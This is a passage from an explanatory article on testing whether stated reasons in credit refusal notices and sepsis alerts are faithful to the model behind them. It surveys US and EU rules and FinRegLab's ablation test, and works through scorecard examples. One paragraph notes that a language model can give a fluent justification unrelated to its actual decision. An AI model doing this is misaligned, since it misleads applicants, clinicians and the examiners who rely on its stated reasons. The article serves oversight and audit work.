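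This in effect requires explanations to be faithful, although the interpretation doesn't use that word. For example, conditional Shapley values can attribute part of a prediction to a field that the model never reads. A lender that listed such a field on a notice would be naming a factor it hadn't scored. Reasons taken from a simpler stand-in model carry a similar risk, and FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) advises lenders not to use such models for notices at all.

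According to the CFPB, the rule doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the notice does say that a factor was too high or too low, that must be accurate. FinRegLab points out that models often learn to treat very low credit card use as riskier than moderate use, in which case "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants.

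Two CFPB circulars explained how Regulation B applied to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse lenders from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders using after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of the results, which is the closest any US credit regulator has come to asking for a faithfulness test. Circular 2023-03 covered lenders who picked reasons from the regulation's sample form that didn't match their real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Regulation B stayed in force, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they have less guidance on how to show that they did.

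### Accurate compared with whom?

Regulation B doesn't specify which comparison group a lender should use. According to FinRegLab, under the official guidance a lender may compare the refused applicant with people whose scores were at or just above the cut-off, or with the average of all applicants. Other methods with similar results are acceptable. Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant's score on each factor fell below the best achievable score, because that comparison doesn't change when the lender moves its cut-off.

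These choices can produce different notices for the same person. Suppose that applicants who barely pass our scorecard average 1.1 on utilisation, 0.6 on debt-to-income and 0.4 on enquiries, and that the best possible values are −1.0, −1.5 and −1.0. The refused applicant's features then add the following to her log-odds of default:

| Comparison | Utilisation | Debt-to-income | Enquiries | Two largest reasons |
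|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Utilisation, enquiries |
| Applicants who barely pass | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.8 | Enquiries, utilisation |
| Best possible score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Utilisation, debt-to-income |

The first two rows give the same reasons in a different order, and the third replaces enquiries with debt. All three describe the scorecard correctly. An examiner therefore can't call a notice inaccurate without knowing which comparison group the lender used. A tester who uses a different group may fail a correct notice.

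### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also follow guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including boosted trees that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own.

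The guidance says little about explanations. It says that banks should assess whether a model's design is sound, and that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than examining the theory behind them. Its discussion of validation doesn't mention any faithfulness test. The guidance is also not enforceable, because the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act when poor management of a model leads to a violation of law, which could include an inaccurate adverse action notice.

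The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with its own bulletin. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 document on how to examine credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

The OCC addressed generative and agentic AI separately in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. ("Super intelligence" has been the federal government's term for AI since an executive order that autumn.) The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC notes that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic. A bank that uses boosted trees to refuse applicants would therefore look to the April guidance; for a language model, it would look mainly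 to the November framework.

The framework treats explanation as a factor in how risky a use of AI is. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can consider whether an output can be traced to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as sending adverse action notices. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting one tier below.

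A language model can write a fluent justification that had no bearing on its decision, so tracing an output to a rationale doesn't test whether the rationale is faithful. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists adversarial testing, subjective testing, red-teaming (in which people try to make the system misbehave) and having one language model judge another's output. These tests would not necessarily detect an unfaithful rationale. For example, a judge that reads only the justification assesses whether it is plausible, not whether it affected the decision.

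The National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises ordinary validation may be insufficient for systems that can give different outputs for similar inputs. This variation also affects ablation. Suppose a language model's log-odds for the same applicant vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a tester runs the model once without her enquiries and once without her debt, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 0.42, while the true difference might be only 0.2. Averaging about 72 runs of each would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05.

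Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. Regulation B is therefore the only binding standard for the reasons on an adverse action notice, whichever kind of model produced the decision. An examiner who wants evidence that the reasons are accurate can ask for an ablation test, but no federal document requires one.

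### Europe and clinical software

European law puts more weight on what the applicant can understand. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different data would have led to a different result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

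The court's suggestion is easy to test. If a lender tells our applicant that she would have been accepted with average utilisation, it can change that one field and rerun the scorecard. Her log-odds fall to −0.2, just below the cut-off of 0, so the statement is true. The judgment doesn't require this test, but a lender that makes such a claim has little excuse for not running it.

The EU's revised consumer-credit rules apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses someone's creditworthiness partly by automated means, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, must give users the information they need to interpret the output. Neither set of rules names a faithfulness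 test. An amendment has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

US law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one, but only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An unfaithful list of reasons doesn't give a doctor that basis, even if the reasons look sensible. Here too, the statute doesn't specify how to show that the stated basis is the real one.

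### The test in FinRegLab's framework

FinRegLab's framework goes further than any of the official documents because it describes a test of the reasons themselves. FinRegLab drafted it with banks in a working group convened by the OCC, but says that the government has not endorsed it and that it doesn't necessarily represent the OCC's views. The framework was published on 9 April 2026, eight days before the agencies replaced their model-risk guidance, so its chapter on the guidance describes the older version.

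The test has five steps:

1. Take an applicant whom the model refuses, and list the reasons for the refusal.
2. Pick one reason, and find all the fields that contribute to it.
3. Replace those fields with the values of a randomly chosen applicant from among the best.
4. Rerun the model, and check that the score has improved and that the reason has dropped down the list.
5. Repeat with other good applicants, and average the improvement.

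The lender can then do the same for reasons left off the notice, to see whether any would have improved the score more.

This method is resample ablation with a selected group of donors. One of its strengths is that it replaces all the fields behind a reason together. In FinRegLab's example, the four fields with the largest Shapley values all count recent missed card payments, so a notice based on single fields would give the same reason four times. Grouping them produces a total of 0.7 for missed payments and leaves room in the notice for high utilisation, high balances and a recent bankruptcy.

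FinRegLab also says that taking the values from a real person helps preserve the relationships between fields, but this is true only for fields within the same reason. The applicant in the example owes $124,058 in unsecured credit and is using 101% of her revolving credit. Utilisation and balances are separate reasons, so the test could give her a good applicant's utilisation while leaving her balances unchanged.

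Checking that a reason drops down the list when its input is improved proves very little about whether the lender named the right reason. In an additive model, every reason passes this check. On the scorecard, replacing enquiries with the best possible value changes their Shapley value from 1.0 to −0.5, so they disappear from the notice. If the lender had wrongly named debt-to-income as the second reason, the same replacement would have changed its value from 0.8 to −1.2, and it would have disappeared too. The check can still catch software errors, such as a phrase linked to the wrong field.

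Comparing the stated reasons with those left off the notice is much more informative, but the result depends on the choice of donors. Suppose the donors are the best applicants, who all have the best possible values. Replacing our applicant's debt-to-income with theirs lowers her log-odds by 2.0, and replacing her enquiries lowers them by 1.5. The test would then reject a notice that names utilisation and enquiries, although those are the right reasons relative to the average applicant. FinRegLab reports that many lenders compute their reasons relative to approved applicants, who also differ from the best applicants. A lender can avoid false alarms by drawing the donors from the group it used for the notice.

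FinRegLab acknowledges that the method provides no perfect ground truth, because high risk can show up in several related fields. The framework has no pass mark, so a lender has to decide how much better an omitted reason must be before leaving it out counts as an error.

### The July 2026 checklist

Sarpong and Commey approach the problem from the research side. Their ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not an agreed standard, covers what a study should disclose about an attribution:

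- the model and the output
- the features and how they are grouped
- the reference input
- the treatment of absent features
- the sampling method
- the mathematical guarantees
- the approximation error
- whether the attribution changes when someone scrambles the model's weights or the training labels
- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that apply

The checklist asks for measures of both faithfulness and stability. Stability means how little the attribution changes when the record changes slightly. The checklist's worked example for a credit model reports only faithfulness, which shows that even a short checklist is easy to fill in badly.

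The example measures faithfulness with infidelity. The tester adds random noise to the record, uses the attribution to predict how the output will change, and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. The output is a probability, so the example's infidelity of 0.012 means the predicted change is typically off by about 11 percentage points, even though 0.012 looks close to perfect.

The scorecard shows that an infidelity score can mislead on its own. With noise of 0.1 standard deviations in each feature, our applicant's correct Shapley values for probability have an infidelity of about 0.0006. An attribution that gives every feature zero scores slightly better, at about 0.0005. With noise this small, the measure mostly tests the model's slopes, which Shapley values don't describe. To interpret the 0.0006, a reader would also need to see the score of an uninformative attribution.

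### A report that a reader can judge

The template below combines the useful parts of both documents with the controls from earlier sections. It is filled in for the scorecard. Our applicant's results come from the scorecard's formula, and the results for the other 999 people are invented.

| Line | Entry for the scorecard |
|---|---|
| Claim | Compared with the average applicant, utilisation and enquiries raised this applicant's risk more than any other two fields |
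| Model and output | The version that made the decision; log-odds of default |
| What the tester ablated | Both stated reasons together, one field each |
| Replacement value | Averages over all of last quarter's applicants except the test cases |
| Population | 1,000 applicants refused last quarter, drawn at random with no filtering |
| Metric and good direction | Fall in log-odds; higher is better, and 0 means no effect |
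| Result for this applicant | 2.8, which takes her probability of default from 0.832 to 0.231 |
| Control | 2.4 for the average random pair; 2.6 for the best alternative pair |
| Second replacement value | Averages over approved applicants: 3.4 for the stated pair, 4.0 for utilisation and debt-to-income |
| Spread across cases | Changing one stated reason would improve no notices under the first replacement value and 30% under the second (95% interval 27–33%) |
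| Spread across groups | Under the second value, 50% of 200 people with thin credit files (43–57%) and 25% of 800 with thick files (22–28%) |
| Software check | Ablating every field gives everyone a probability of 0.119 |
| Known failures | Utilisation and debt-to-income both depend on card debt, so replacing one can contradict the other; the test doesn't cover the wording of the notice |

The notice passes for this applicant because no other pair of fields produces a larger fall under the comparison specified in the claim. However, the margin over the next pair is only 0.2, and the line for the second replacement value shows that the result reverses when the comparison is with approved applicants. The reversal doesn't make the notice wrong, but the lender has to be able to explain why it chose the average applicant as the comparison.

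The line for groups would concern a regulator more. At least one of the two reasons depends on the comparison group for half of the people with thin credit files, twice the rate for people with thick files. The lender may have a good explanation, because someone with a short credit history might have several factors of similar size, so small changes reorder them.

The zero in the line above it is not evidence that the lender chose good reasons. The lender chose them with the same averages that the first test used, so for an additive scorecard the test can only catch software errors. A zero would be more informative for a model with interactions.

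FinRegLab's framework and the checklist each cover part of this template:

| Line | FinRegLab | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester ablated | All fields behind a reason | Features and their grouping |
| Replacement value | Values from the best applicants | Reference input for the attribution |
| Metric | Improvement in score | Any of several, with no need to state the good direction |
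| Control | Reasons left off the notice | Scrambled weights or labels |
| Second replacement value | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Interval across donors | Sampling error and stability |
| Spread across groups | No | No |
| Known failures | Discussed, but not a line in a report | Yes |

Neither asks for a second replacement value or for results by group. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution can depend on its reference input without being a failure, provided the researcher states which input was used. That is reasonable for a research paper, because readers can rerun the analysis with another reference input. An examiner usually can't, and the applicant never can, so the lender should report how much the result changes with a different reference input.

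### What an examiner should look at

An examiner needs every line of the template, but the claim and the replacement value matter most. If the lender computes its reasons relative to approved applicants but tests them against the average of all applicants, the results don't test the lender's claim. The control is the next most important, because the stated pair achieves 2.8, only slightly more than the 2.4 for a random pair.

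The examiner should then ask for individual notices as well as average results. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A wrong reason on a notice is one such event, because it could seriously harm the person who receives it.

If an examiner checks 60 randomly chosen notices and finds no errors, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 notices with no errors. An input ablation needs only a few runs of the model per notice, so testing 300 is feasible for most lenders.

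The same approach works when a vendor keeps its model secret, as long as the bank can submit altered records. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive the vendor's code or data, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance. The contract must therefore allow enough test runs, and the vendor must disclose which group its reasons refer to.

The examiner also has to read the notices, because an ablation test doesn't check their wording. FinRegLab suggests watching how often each reason appears over time. A sudden change may mean that the applicants, the model or its explanations have changed. Repeating the ablation tests would help to identify which.

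### What a clinician needs at the bedside

A hospital's safety committee needs a report as detailed as an examiner's, but the report should ablate each test result in two ways, by replacing it with the average and by deleting the test. It should also cover correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases separately, and count patients instead of hourly readings.

A doctor responding to a sepsis alert has no use for most of this. A comprehensiveness score wouldn't help her decide whether to start antibiotics, and a long report could delay her. What she can use is the outcome of the test for this patient, in words. For the earlier patient with a lactate of 5, the alert might read:

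> The main reason for this alert is a lactate of 5.0, compared with a ward average of 2.0. About a third of lactate's effect on this alert comes from the test having been ordered, not from the result. Among patients whose alerts last year had lactate as the main reason, one in four had sepsis.

The first sentence gives the reason and the comparison. The second is based on the two ablations described earlier for this patient. The figure in the third is invented, but a real one would come from patients' outcomes, because an alarm can be false even when the reason given for it is faithful to the model.

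The display should also indicate when the test doesn't support an explanation. If the committee's report shows that the stated reasons do no better than random ones for patients on dialysis, alerts for those patients should omit the reasons and tell the doctor why. If two replacement values give different main reasons, the software could name both without ranking them. Showing only one would give the doctor more confidence in the ranking than the test supports.
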